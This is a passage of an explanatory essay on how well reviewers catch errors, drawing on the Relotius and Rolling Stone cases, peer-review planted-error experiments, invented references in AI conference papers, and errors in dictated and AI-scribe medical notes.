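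Moreno called Geyer on 16 November and emailed him detailed evidence two days later. The commission judged that the email made the allegation of fraud clear, and noted that someone could have settled the matter by contacting Maloof through Instagram or calling the photographer who had taken his picture. Geyer and Fichtner instead asked Relotius for a written reply, which gave him time to invent more evidence. On 30 November *Der Spiegel* printed a cover story on climate change in which Relotius described the Pacific island of Kiribati, where he had never been.

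That same day Moreno, who was in the United States for another assignment, drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona. He showed a photograph of Relotius to Tim Foley, one of the militiamen in the story, who said on video that he had never met him. Four days later Maloof said the same and showed that his hands didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described. Relotius responded with an email from Foley's wife that he had altered to suggest he had met Foley. To show how easy it was to fake an email, Moreno had a friend create an account in another militiaman's name and send the magazine an absurd confession to three killings.

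Fichtner began to doubt Relotius seriously only on 11 December, when Moreno reported that Kaepernick's lawyer had also denied that an interview took place. In the early hours of 13 December, a colleague got Relotius to talk. The magazine then opened his work email account, found the original message from Foley's wife and obtained a confession, almost a month after Moreno's first warning.

Moreno's own name was on the story, which gave him a reason to persist that an ordinary checker would not have. According to Schuler's *Telling it like it is*, he also thought it helped that he had never met Relotius. But new evidence from the people in the story finally exposed Relotius. Another editor would not have known what Maloof's hands looked like, however carefully they read the manuscript.

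### Rolling Stone and the overruled query

On 19 November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", Sabrina Rubin Erdely's article centred on a University of Virginia student, whom it called Jackie, and her account of a gang rape at a fraternity house. The magazine effectively retracted that account on 5 December and later asked Columbia University's journalism school to investigate. Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz received Erdely's reporting records and the drafts, according to *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*. *Rolling Stone's investigation* (2015) found no evidence that Erdely had invented anything, but found that she had relied on Jackie's account without verifying it. The local police said they had found "no substantive basis" to support Jackie's account.

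Erdely's editor, Sean Woods, knew about the most serious gaps. Jackie had described meeting three friends after the attack, and the article quoted them unflatteringly, but Erdely had not spoken to any of them. In her first draft, she had marked the dialogue as coming only from Jackie. She also had not identified the man who supposedly organised the attack. When Jackie stopped replying to messages about him, the editors agreed to stop looking and to give him a pseudonym. Woods also cut a sentence disclosing that Jackie would not reveal the man's full name.

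The fact-checker had better access to sources than the checker at *Der Spiegel*, but relied heavily on one of them, Jackie. They spent more than four hours on the phone. Jackie described events vividly and corrected her on details, and the fact-checker finished without doubts. A source who corrects the checker is usually a good sign, but rechecking an account with the person who gave it can't show whether it is true.

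She did notice that a quotation from one of the friends had come from Jackie. She wrote on a draft, "Any way we can confirm with him?" and pressed Woods and Erdely about it, but they decided to leave the passage unchanged. She did not take the problem to Coco McPherson, the head of checking, who later said that editors "above my pay grade" had decided not to contact the friends. Will Dana, the managing editor, had assumed that fact-checking would resolve any remaining gaps. McPherson read the final draft and raised no objection because she trusted everyone involved.

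The checker questioned the sourcing of a quotation, not the rape itself, so the editors did not ignore a warning that the rape account was unreliable. But she had found a place where one telephone call would probably have uncovered the problem. The friend told the Columbia investigators that the conversation quoted in the article had never happened. Erdely said that if she had known this, she would immediately have looked for a different case. Coll told Columbia Journalism Review (2015) that he considered the handling of the three friends the most important failure.

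A checker's catch rate therefore depends on authority as well as skill. If a checker notices 80% of the errors but editors act on only three-quarters of the queries, the catch rate is 60%. The investigators wrote that checkers, who are often younger than the people they check, must have the power to challenge senior colleagues. That power would have done little against Relotius, because his checker raised no objection for anyone to overrule. *Der Spiegel* needed access to the people in his stories and a rule requiring even star reporters to provide it. At *Rolling Stone*, a rule against publishing damaging quotations without contacting the people quoted would probably have been enough. Its senior editors nevertheless told the investigators that they saw no need to change their system.

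### Catch rates and agreement between fact-checkers

No one appears to have published a catch rate for magazine fact-checking. A magazine could estimate one by counting the errors its checkers corrected on saved proofs and then having other people recheck the printed stories against the sources. If the checkers corrected 30 errors and the second group found another 10, the catch rate would be about 75%, or lower if both groups missed some. *Der Spiegel* rechecked Relotius's texts, but the commission did not calculate a rate, and a serial fabricator's work would be a poor guide to fact-checking in general.

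Counting corrections alone would not be enough to judge how well checkers catch errors. Peter Canby, the long-time head of checking at *The New Yorker*, recalled in *Columbia Journalism Review* that his checkers spent two months on work that had taken Neil Sheehan sixteen years to write, and found nothing wrong. The checkers may have been excellent, but a story with no errors can't show how many they would have caught.

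It is easier to measure how often separate fact-checking organisations reach the same verdict, and researchers have done so. These organisations assess public statements by politicians and others, usually after the statements have spread, whereas magazine checkers work on unpublished drafts. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both.

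In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Lim reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for the statements that both had checked. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of verdicts that agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two organisations agree on 30% of statements, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed on about 66%. Lim considered this too low by the standards of social science. The published paper gives a somewhat more favourable assessment of the fact-checkers, who agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements in between.

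Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found much closer agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact. In 22,349 articles published from 2016 to 2022, they identified 749 claims that both organisations had assessed and, after adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, found only one conflicting verdict. The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because the level of agreement depends heavily on whether "false" and "mostly false" count as a disagreement. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, examined verdicts on Donald Trump's statements and likewise concluded that the choice of statements and the rating scales explained much of the apparent disagreement.

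Close agreement is useful evidence that the verdicts aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are correct. If two organisations each rated 90% of claims false at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The claims that both choose to check may also be unusually easy, and 749 pairs would make up only about 7% of the articles that Lee and colleagues collected.

Two fact-checkers who consult the same faulty record will make the same mistake. Fact-checkers can compare politicians' statements about taxes or crime with public statistics, but magazine checkers often have to verify private events with few witnesses. If two organisations had each checked the *Rolling Stone* story by interviewing only Jackie, they would probably have agreed that it was true.

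## Peer review: planted errors and invented references

Researchers have planted errors in papers to measure how many of them reviewers at medical journals catch. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to outside experts, who list its problems and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. The editor then decides. Reviewers usually see the manuscript but not the patient files or laboratory records behind it, so their access to sources is closer to a copy editor's than to a magazine fact-checker's. References are the main exception, since anyone can look up a cited paper, but reviewers at leading AI conferences have recently let through references to papers that don't exist.

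### Planted errors in medical papers

Baxt, Waeckerle and Berlin (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, wrote a report of a fictitious drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of those who replied, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers found about 34% of the major errors on average. The average was 39% for the 117 who recommended rejection, 30% for the 67 who asked for revisions, and 17% for the 15 who recommended acceptance.

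In the same year, Godlee and colleagues (1998) published *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*. They added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. They also removed the authors' names from some copies and asked some reviewers to sign their reports, but neither measure affected how many weaknesses reviewers found.

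In this experiment, Godlee and colleagues combined the results of two groups that had the same instructions, only one of which knew it was taking part in a study. The average was 1.9. This figure can't show whether the two groups differed, but it gives no sign that reviewers who know about a test read much more carefully, which is a common worry about planted errors.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest experiment. The researchers recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them all the same three papers over the course of the study. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found only about one of the five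 minor errors.

| Experiment | Journal | Major errors planted | Average found by one reviewer | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | *BMJ* | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | *BMJ* | 9 | 2.6 to 3.0 | 29% to 33% |

A single reviewer therefore catches roughly a quarter to a third of the major errors in a medical trial, at least of the kinds researchers think of planting. Reviewers vary a lot. The standard deviation for the first *BMJ* paper was 1.9 errors, so some reviewers must have found five or more while others found one or none.

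The error that Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flawed procedure for deciding by chance which patients receive the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. This may be because a reviewer can spot a bad randomisation procedure from the methods section alone, but has to know or look up other research to see that a paper misdescribes its context.

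These figures may understate how many errors reviewers can catch, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, advise reviewers who find such a flaw to stop and tell the editor that they have not reviewed the rest. But early stopping can't be the main reason reviewers missed errors, because those who did not reject the papers had no such reason to stop and still found fewer errors than those who rejected them.

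Reviewers who catch few errors can still reach a sound decision. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, most reviewers recommended rejection although they had missed most of the errors. If the editor followed that advice, none of the errors would reach the journal's readers. But the authors could then correct only the errors the first reviewers had listed and send the paper to another journal.

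### Training, checklists and specialists

The *BMJ* experiment also tested training. The researchers assigned some reviewers to a workshop, some to a self-taught package and the rest to no training. In an earlier paper on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues reported that the two trained groups found on average 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors in the next paper, while the untrained group found 2.13. This difference had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which was the right advice for papers with so many major errors but might not be for ordinary ones.

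*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 22 randomised trials. Training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, and checklists had no effect on the quality of the final paper. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers did not help either. Reviewers wrote slightly better reports when they were told that others would learn their names.

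The discouraging result for training is weak evidence about error detection, because most of the trials in this analysis scored reports on a quality scale and did not count the errors reviewers found. Bruce and colleagues also used only the last of the three *BMJ* papers, which reviewers read after the benefit had faded. A later review of 10 studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. The *BMJ* results suggest that a journal would have to repeat the training regularly to maintain even a slight improvement.

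Adding a statistician worked better. Two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, with 105 manuscripts in total, compared ordinary review with and without an added statistical reviewer. Papers with a statistical reviewer ended up 0.58 standard deviations better on a scale for the quality of research reports. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paper in that group would score higher than about 72% of the papers in the other group. This fits the railway-signalling experiment, since a statistician looks for different problems from a physician. However, the same team ran both trials at a single journal, and the true effect could be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.98 standard deviations.

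The same journal also tried adding a review based on reporting guidelines, which list the information a paper should contain. Cobo and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, found that 43% of papers with the extra review improved, compared with 20% of the others. The difference in average quality was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The effect may have been modest partly because authors followed the conventional reviewers' suggestions more closely than those from the extra review. Some problems may therefore have been found but gone uncorrected, as happened with the overruled query at *Rolling Stone*.

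### What several reviewers find together

Editors usually ask for more than one review, so a paper's readers depend on what all the reviewers find. Three reviewers who each caught 29% of the major errors independently would together catch 64%. But the *BMJ* reviewers found biased randomisation much more often than other errors, which means reviewers would tend to find the same errors, so 64% is too high.

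Suppose, in a made-up example, that 70% of reviewers notice each of two conspicuous errors and 17% notice each of the other seven. One reviewer still finds about 2.6 of the nine on average. Three reviewers chosen at random would together find about 4.9, or 55%, and nearly all the errors they missed would be inconspicuous. But editors do not choose reviewers at random, and three from the same specialty may miss the same errors and so find fewer in total.

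*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (Moher and Altman, 2015) cites Hopewell and colleagues' study of published trials, in which ordinary peer review identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. These papers had gone through real journals, so the figure presumably reflects everything the reviewers wrote. A reporting deficiency is usually missing information, such as how the researchers concealed who was getting the drug, and readers may find an omission harder to notice than a false statement. Some reviewers may also have noticed an omission but not thought it worth mentioning.

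Houghton cites strong evidence that reviewers agree on whether to publish a paper little more often than chance would predict. Reviewers who disagree may have noticed different problems, which would be a reason to add reviewers. But they may also have noticed the same flaw, which one considers fatal and the other minor. They can also disagree about a paper's importance while both overlooking an error in its equations.

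### Errors in published AI papers

The best large study of errors at AI conferences is an audit of published papers, though similar planted-error experiments would be useful. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. It excluded matters of judgment and surface slips such as grammar. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 54% of them were in mathematics or formulas.

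The researchers then examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the program found 60% of them. If both percentages held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because the 60 papers all contained at least one mistake that the program had marked as potentially serious, and because natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

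Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 of the 263 could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the rise, since the number also increased when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages.

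Like the newspaper audits, this one can't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors or authors submitted more of them. Reviewers may have missed a larger share because they had many more submissions to handle. ICLR received 1,013 in 2018 and 19,619 for its 2026 conference.

### References to papers that do not exist

Language models can invent references to papers that do not exist, with believable titles, plausible authors and real journals. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, searched for such references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its program flagged references that it could not find online or in academic databases, and its staff checked each one. They identified 100 references in 53 papers as probably invented. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

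Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by what was wrong with them. Sixty-six were entirely invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real group of authors with the title of a paper they never wrote. Four gave a working identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it without reading the title might have been reassured. Two contained unfilled placeholders, one of which listed the author as "Firstname Lastname".

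Ansari concludes that every reference combined several kinds of falsification and that this helps explain why reviewers missed them. The 100% figure is not good evidence for that, because Ansari assigned every reference both a main and a secondary category. The reviewers probably missed the placeholders for a simpler reason, which is that they did not read those entries at all. Anyone who read them could see without searching a database that "Firstname Lastname" is not a researcher.

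Researchers have found the same problem in other fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and their workshops. It found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025. These are minimum figures, since the researchers looked only at references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

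Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, studied research on computing education. They found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main American conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The number of affected papers rose less sharply, from three to seven. The number of papers is a better measure for comparing years, because a single careless author can sharply raise the count of references. At a British conference, for example, one paper contained seven invented references.

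Even after this increase, invented references are rare. If NeurIPS papers cite about as many works as the language-technology papers, which averaged 42, the 4,841 papers contained roughly 200,000 references. The 100 known invented references would be about one in 2,000. A reviewer who looked up every reference might review dozens of papers without finding an invented one, and would have little encouragement to continue.

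### Why more reviewers did not help

Ansari infers from the errors reviewers missed that they don't normally check references. If nobody looks up the references, each reviewer has almost no chance of catching an invented one, and five reviewers are no better than one. Three to five reviewers would be a strong defence if each had even a moderate chance of catching it.

Guidance for reviewers gives them little reason to check references. Del Mar and Hoffmann list referencing errors among a paper's minor flaws, alongside clumsy writing and unclear tables. In a survey they cite, reviewers of medical trials said their most important tasks were judging the risk of bias and checking that the conclusions matched the results. Editors mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic mattered. Treating referencing errors as minor was sensible when they were usually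 wrong page numbers.

Looking up the references would also take a lot of time. The language-technology papers had a median of 39 references, which would take 78 minutes at two minutes each. The untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 108 minutes on the entire review. If all five reviewers of a paper looked up its references, four would be repeating the first one's work. It would make more sense for one person or program to check them once.

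Everyone involved could also assume that someone else had checked the references. Co-authors may trust whoever compiled the list, and reviewers may trust the authors, much as the television crew at *Der Spiegel* trusted the documentation department. Authors may also have added some invented references after review, for example in a new paragraph on related work, so that no reviewer saw them. Sakai and colleagues point out that conference authors are largely responsible for correcting their own references, and that outsiders can't tell whether the final version contains the corrections reviewers requested.

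Looking up an invented reference does not always expose it either. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly published at ACL 2024, that at least two real papers cite. An author could have copied the reference from Google Scholar without using AI, and a reviewer who checked there would have found the same entry. Both would have missed the error because they relied on the same source, as with the mistakes Relotius copied from British newspapers. The remedy is also similar, since the reviewer has to check the original source, in this case the conference proceedings.

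### How many invented references did reviewers stop?

None of these studies shows how many invented references reviewers caught, so the 100 that got through at NeurIPS aren't enough to calculate a catch rate. Reviewers and editors may have stopped many others by requesting corrections or rejecting the papers.

Sakai and colleagues come closest to an answer by comparing submitted papers with accepted ones. Authors submit papers for the main conferences through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review, and some allow it to make their submissions public. In the round linked to EMNLP 2025, 24.3% of the public submissions had at least one reference that the researchers' program could not match to a known paper, compared with 18.8% of the papers accepted at that conference. For ACL 2025, the figures were 30.3% and 17.7%. The researchers conclude that peer review filters out such papers to some extent.

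That is weak evidence that reviewers noticed the references. Most unmatched references turn out to be real, and only about one submission in six was public in those rounds. The accepted papers also included workshop papers, many of which would have taken a different route. The researchers acknowledge that reviewers may have rejected the papers with bad references because they were weak in other ways. GPTZero found more than 50 invented references among submissions to ICLR 2026, and Ansari notes that reviewers had given some of these papers an average of eight out of ten. Those reviewers either did not see the invented references or did not think they mattered much.

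A conference could get the missing figure from its own records by searching all submissions, including rejected ones, for invented references, then reading the reviews to count how often someone pointed one out. Comparing the submitted and final versions would show how many invented references the authors removed and how many they added. Denny and colleagues think the problem is probably larger among submissions than in published papers.

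### Does an invented reference invalidate a paper?

A paper's findings can still be correct if it cites an invented reference. A valid proof, for example, remains valid when the introduction cites a survey that nobody wrote. Sakai and colleagues argue that the conferences accepted the affected papers for their substantive contributions and should not penalise the authors afterwards. They would ask for a correction when a paper contains only a few invented references, since small citation errors have always been common and databases sometimes cause them.

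Ansari rejects this defence. References show readers that earlier work supports a claim, let them trace that work, and credit the people who did it. An invented reference does none of this, but a reader can still find the right paper when a name is misspelled. Denny and colleagues found 30 invented references across several conferences and a journal in computing education. Of these, 17 credited a real title to at least some false authors. One well-known paper on AI code generation was credited to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

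Both sides have a point, because references serve different purposes. Deleting an invented paper doesn't affect the argument if it is one of six cited for an uncontroversial remark, but it leaves a step in the argument unsupported if no other source backs that step. The most serious case is a paper whose references are its data, such as a review that combines earlier studies. Resnik and Hosseini, whom Denny and colleagues cite, argue that inventing references in such a paper may be research misconduct.

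An invented reference also shows that the authors cited a paper they had not read, whether the reference came from a language model or a faulty database. Like Relotius's small errors, this is a good reason to check the rest of the work more carefully, though it does not show that the experiments are wrong.

### Automated reference checks

Whether a reference exists is one of the few things about it that a program can check easily. Sakai and colleagues used software to extract about 742,000 references from PDFs. A second program took those that seemed to come from the ACL conferences or arXiv and compared their titles with several databases. It flagged a title if no known paper's title matched at least 90% of its characters, which left 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then had to search by hand for only these, less than 1% of the references extracted.

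People remained necessary because only 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers contained an invented reference. Most of the rest had real references that the software had misread or could not find. A conference could reduce the false alarms by flagging only papers with several unmatched references, but it would then miss most of the affected papers. The results of Sakai and colleagues show the trade-off:

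| Unmatched references needed to flag a paper | Papers flagged | Papers with an invented reference | Share of flags that were right | Share of the 295 affected papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% | 20% |

Automatically rejecting every flagged paper would therefore be unfair to most of the authors. Some flags are also wrong. Denny and colleagues closely examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the reference was correct and the publisher's data were faulty, often because of special characters in a name. They recommend that programs show the reason for each flag, leave the decision to a person and report to authors before reviewers see the paper.

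Ansari proposes requiring such a check at submission, as many publishers already require a plagiarism check. It would test whether the cited work exists, whether the authors, title, venue and date belong together, and whether any identifier leads to the right paper. Ansari estimates that the check would catch the vast majority of the 100 references from NeurIPS. But an automated search found those references, so we can't use them to estimate how many invented references such a search would miss.

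Many of the measures venues have announced so far are penalties. According to Denny and colleagues, some computing education venues now list invented references as grounds for rejecting a paper without review, and arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit them. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the SIGCSE proceedings, warns that problems caused by AI use may lead to retraction. Penalties give authors a reason to check their references, but penalties work only if someone detects the false ones. They are also hard to apply fairly when an author may have copied the reference from a database.

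Even a perfect check that cited papers exist would miss real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. That problem is older than language models. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Simon and colleagues, which found that authors in computing education research did not always represent the conclusions of cited papers accurately. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to open the cited paper and compare it with the claim, as a magazine fact-checker would.

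## Dictated medical notes: errors counted after each stage

Researchers can count the errors left in dictated medical notes after each review stage by comparing the notes with the recordings. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* for 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. The speech recognition software made 8,161 errors in the notes. After a professional transcriptionist edited them, 461 errors remained, and 328 remained after the doctors signed them.

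The software only turned speech into text, whereas current AI systems write a summary from the audio of a whole consultation, so the software's rate of 7.4 errors per 100 words is mostly of historical interest. But the study is a rare measurement of what two people, one after the other, do with the same machine-written draft.

### Catch rates of the transcriptionist and the doctor

An error was any word missing, added or wrong in the note compared with the recording. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care. In one draft, the software wrote that a patient "did agree" with a recommendation when the doctor had said the patient disagreed.

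The transcriptionists removed 7,700 of the 8,161 errors, or 94%. The doctors removed 133 of the remaining 461, or 29%. The drafts had 468 clinically significant errors. The transcriptionists removed 91% of these, leaving 41, and the doctors removed 49% of the rest, leaving 21 in the signed notes.

| | Software draft | After transcriptionist | After doctor | Transcriptionist's catch rate | Doctor's catch rate |
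|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 | 94% | 29% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 | 91% | 49% |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 94% | 24% |
| Wrong words | 2,482 | 171 | 99 | 93% | 42% |
| Added words | 2,200 | 99 | 81 | 96% | 18% |
| Discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 | 95% | 16% |
| Office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 | 95% | 59% |
| Operative notes | 1,756 | 138 | 112 | 92% | 19% |

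These are net figures. A doctor who corrected three errors and introduced one would appear to have removed two, so both reviewers may have caught slightly more than the table shows.

### Why the transcriptionists removed so many errors

The transcriptionists worked from the recording, and editing the text was their whole job. They also had many errors to find, an average of 38 per note. Many were conspicuous, such as "cereal" for "serial" and "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. Others left plausible sentences. One draft stated that there was no obstruction of the bile duct, but a transcriptionist could hear on the recording that the doctor had said there was one.

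The recording probably helped most with missing words. Transcriptionists fixed about the same share of missing words as of wrong ones, while doctors fixed 24% of the missing words and 42% of the wrong ones. A missing word is hard to notice when the sentence still makes sense, unless you know what should be there. But the doctors fixed an even smaller share of added words, so missing words were not the only errors they tended to overlook.

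Zhou and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so their figures can't show how much of the 94% came from having the recording, the transcriptionists' training, or the large number of easy errors.

### Why the doctors removed fewer

The doctors knew the patients, could consult their medical records, and could notice if they had dictated the wrong thing. But the process that Zhou and colleagues describe did not have them listen to the recording. Half the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature, and one waited 146 days, so the doctors' memory of what they had said would often have faded.

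The doctors also had far fewer errors to find. The edited notes contained about one error every 240 words, and 91 of the 217 had none. The transcriptionist had already missed the remaining errors while listening to the recording, so even a careful doctor would probably have caught a smaller share of the errors than the transcriptionist did.

But some doctors apparently did not read carefully. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Such a mark is obvious to anyone who reads the line, like the author named "Firstname Lastname" in a conference paper. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many marks the transcriptionists left, so we can't calculate how often doctors left them unfilled.

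Doctors removed 49% of the clinically significant errors but only 27% of the others, perhaps because they didn't bother to correct harmless wording. Errors involving medication fell from 15 to 6, while errors involving the physical examination stayed at 15. A doctor may well remember which drug they prescribed but not the exact temperature they measured. But with so few errors of each type, the difference could be partly chance.

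The doctors also caught a much higher share of errors in office notes (59%) than in discharge summaries and operative notes (17% combined). One of the two organisations supplied all the office notes, so the difference could come from the type of note or from the habits of that organisation's doctors.

The 29% covers only differences from the recording, so it leaves out part of what the doctors contributed. They also added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37.

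### How accurate the counts are

A pharmacy or medical student, supervised by two physicians, made the true record by replaying each recording at different speeds and typing what the doctor had said. If a drug name was partly inaudible, the student could look it up in the patient's medication list. The student also used the transcriptionist's version as a reference, which may have made the transcriptionists' error count too low. If the student accepted one of their mishearings, it would have gone into the true record and not been counted as an error.

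A computational linguist and a medical student then compared the notes with the true record and marked the errors, but each overlooked many. On a sample of 33 notes that both marked, they found 329 errors between them, only 171 of which were on both lists. Zhou and colleagues report that each annotator missed an average of about 22% of the errors the other had found, but their counts imply a higher rate. If the other 158 errors were split evenly, each annotator missed 79 of the 250 that the other had found, or 32%, and no other split would bring the average below 24%. By Pólya's method, both would have missed about another 36.

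Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words. Missed errors would distort the catch rates only if the annotators missed a larger share at one stage than at another. They probably missed a larger share in the edited notes, since Zhou and colleagues say errors there are often harder to identify. But even if the annotators found 90% of the errors in the software's drafts and only 68% of those in the edited notes, the transcriptionists' catch rate would still be about 93%.

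The published paper contains a similar slip. One table gives 239 errors in office notes after the transcriptionists' edits, while another gives 128. The figure of 128 must be right, because it brings the total for the three types of note to the reported 461. With 239, the total would be 572, and the doctors' catch rate for office notes would appear to be 78%. The error rate and average per note printed beside the 239 are consistent with it, so a reviewer who checked only that row would have found nothing wrong. Adding up the column would have exposed the mistake, but neither the eleven authors nor the journal's review caught it.

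### Notes that AI writes from a conversation

The newer systems, known as AI scribes, record a conversation between a clinician and a patient. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, a language model writes a draft note from it, and the clinician edits and approves the draft. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues explain in *For the record* (2026) that some products keep the recording and transcript while others delete them. Usually, then, there is no transcriptionist, and the clinician who reviews the draft may have no recording to check it against. Zhou and colleagues had warned that leaving all the editing to doctors could increase errors if they could not review their notes adequately.

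No comparable catch rate seems to exist for AI scribes. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out that studies of these systems have mostly measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the systems' errors. They propose planting errors in AI-written notes after simulated consultations, mainly to train and test medical students and junior doctors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and used language models to search the 565 notes they produced for errors. They confirmed at least one failure in 31% of the notes. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations during telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy.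 This error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

That 31% depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When Fox and colleagues gave one model the same suspected errors twice, it confirmed 9% of them under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. Two clinicians checked 33 confirmed failures between them and upheld 32, so the confirmed failures are mostly real. But the clinicians also accepted nearly all the suspected errors that the strict procedure had rejected. The scribes had no access to patient records, and having them might have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those two kinds of error, the 31% falls to 25%.

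### What clinicians edit and what they report

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. About 5% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

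The software company also supplied editing data for 960 notes from the pilot. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unchanged. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no error that the doctors considered more than negligible, so an unchanged note doesn't by itself show that a doctor approved an error. Heavy editing doesn't show that a doctor caught the important errors either, since much of it may be stylistic.

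In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Forty per cent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses; some passages fell into more than one category. For example, clinicians changed "Keppra one pump" to a dose of 500 mg, and "due to" to "likely due to". This is good evidence that clinicians change the content of notes as well as the wording. But the researchers had no recordings, so they couldn't tell whether an edit corrected an error or how many errors the clinicians left in.

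Clinicians rarely report the errors they find. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 consultations in which 470 doctors at a large American hospital system used an AI scribe. The doctors sent written feedback on 467 of them, or 0.9%. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 doctors wrote none. A doctor can correct a draft without telling anyone, so a low number of complaints, as with newspaper corrections, doesn't mean there were few errors.

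In *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026), 32% of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes said they encountered errors often or always. Most considered the errors minor or moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical. Only 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. The respondents were volunteers and early adopters, and they could report only the errors they had noticed.

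### Why omissions are harder to see

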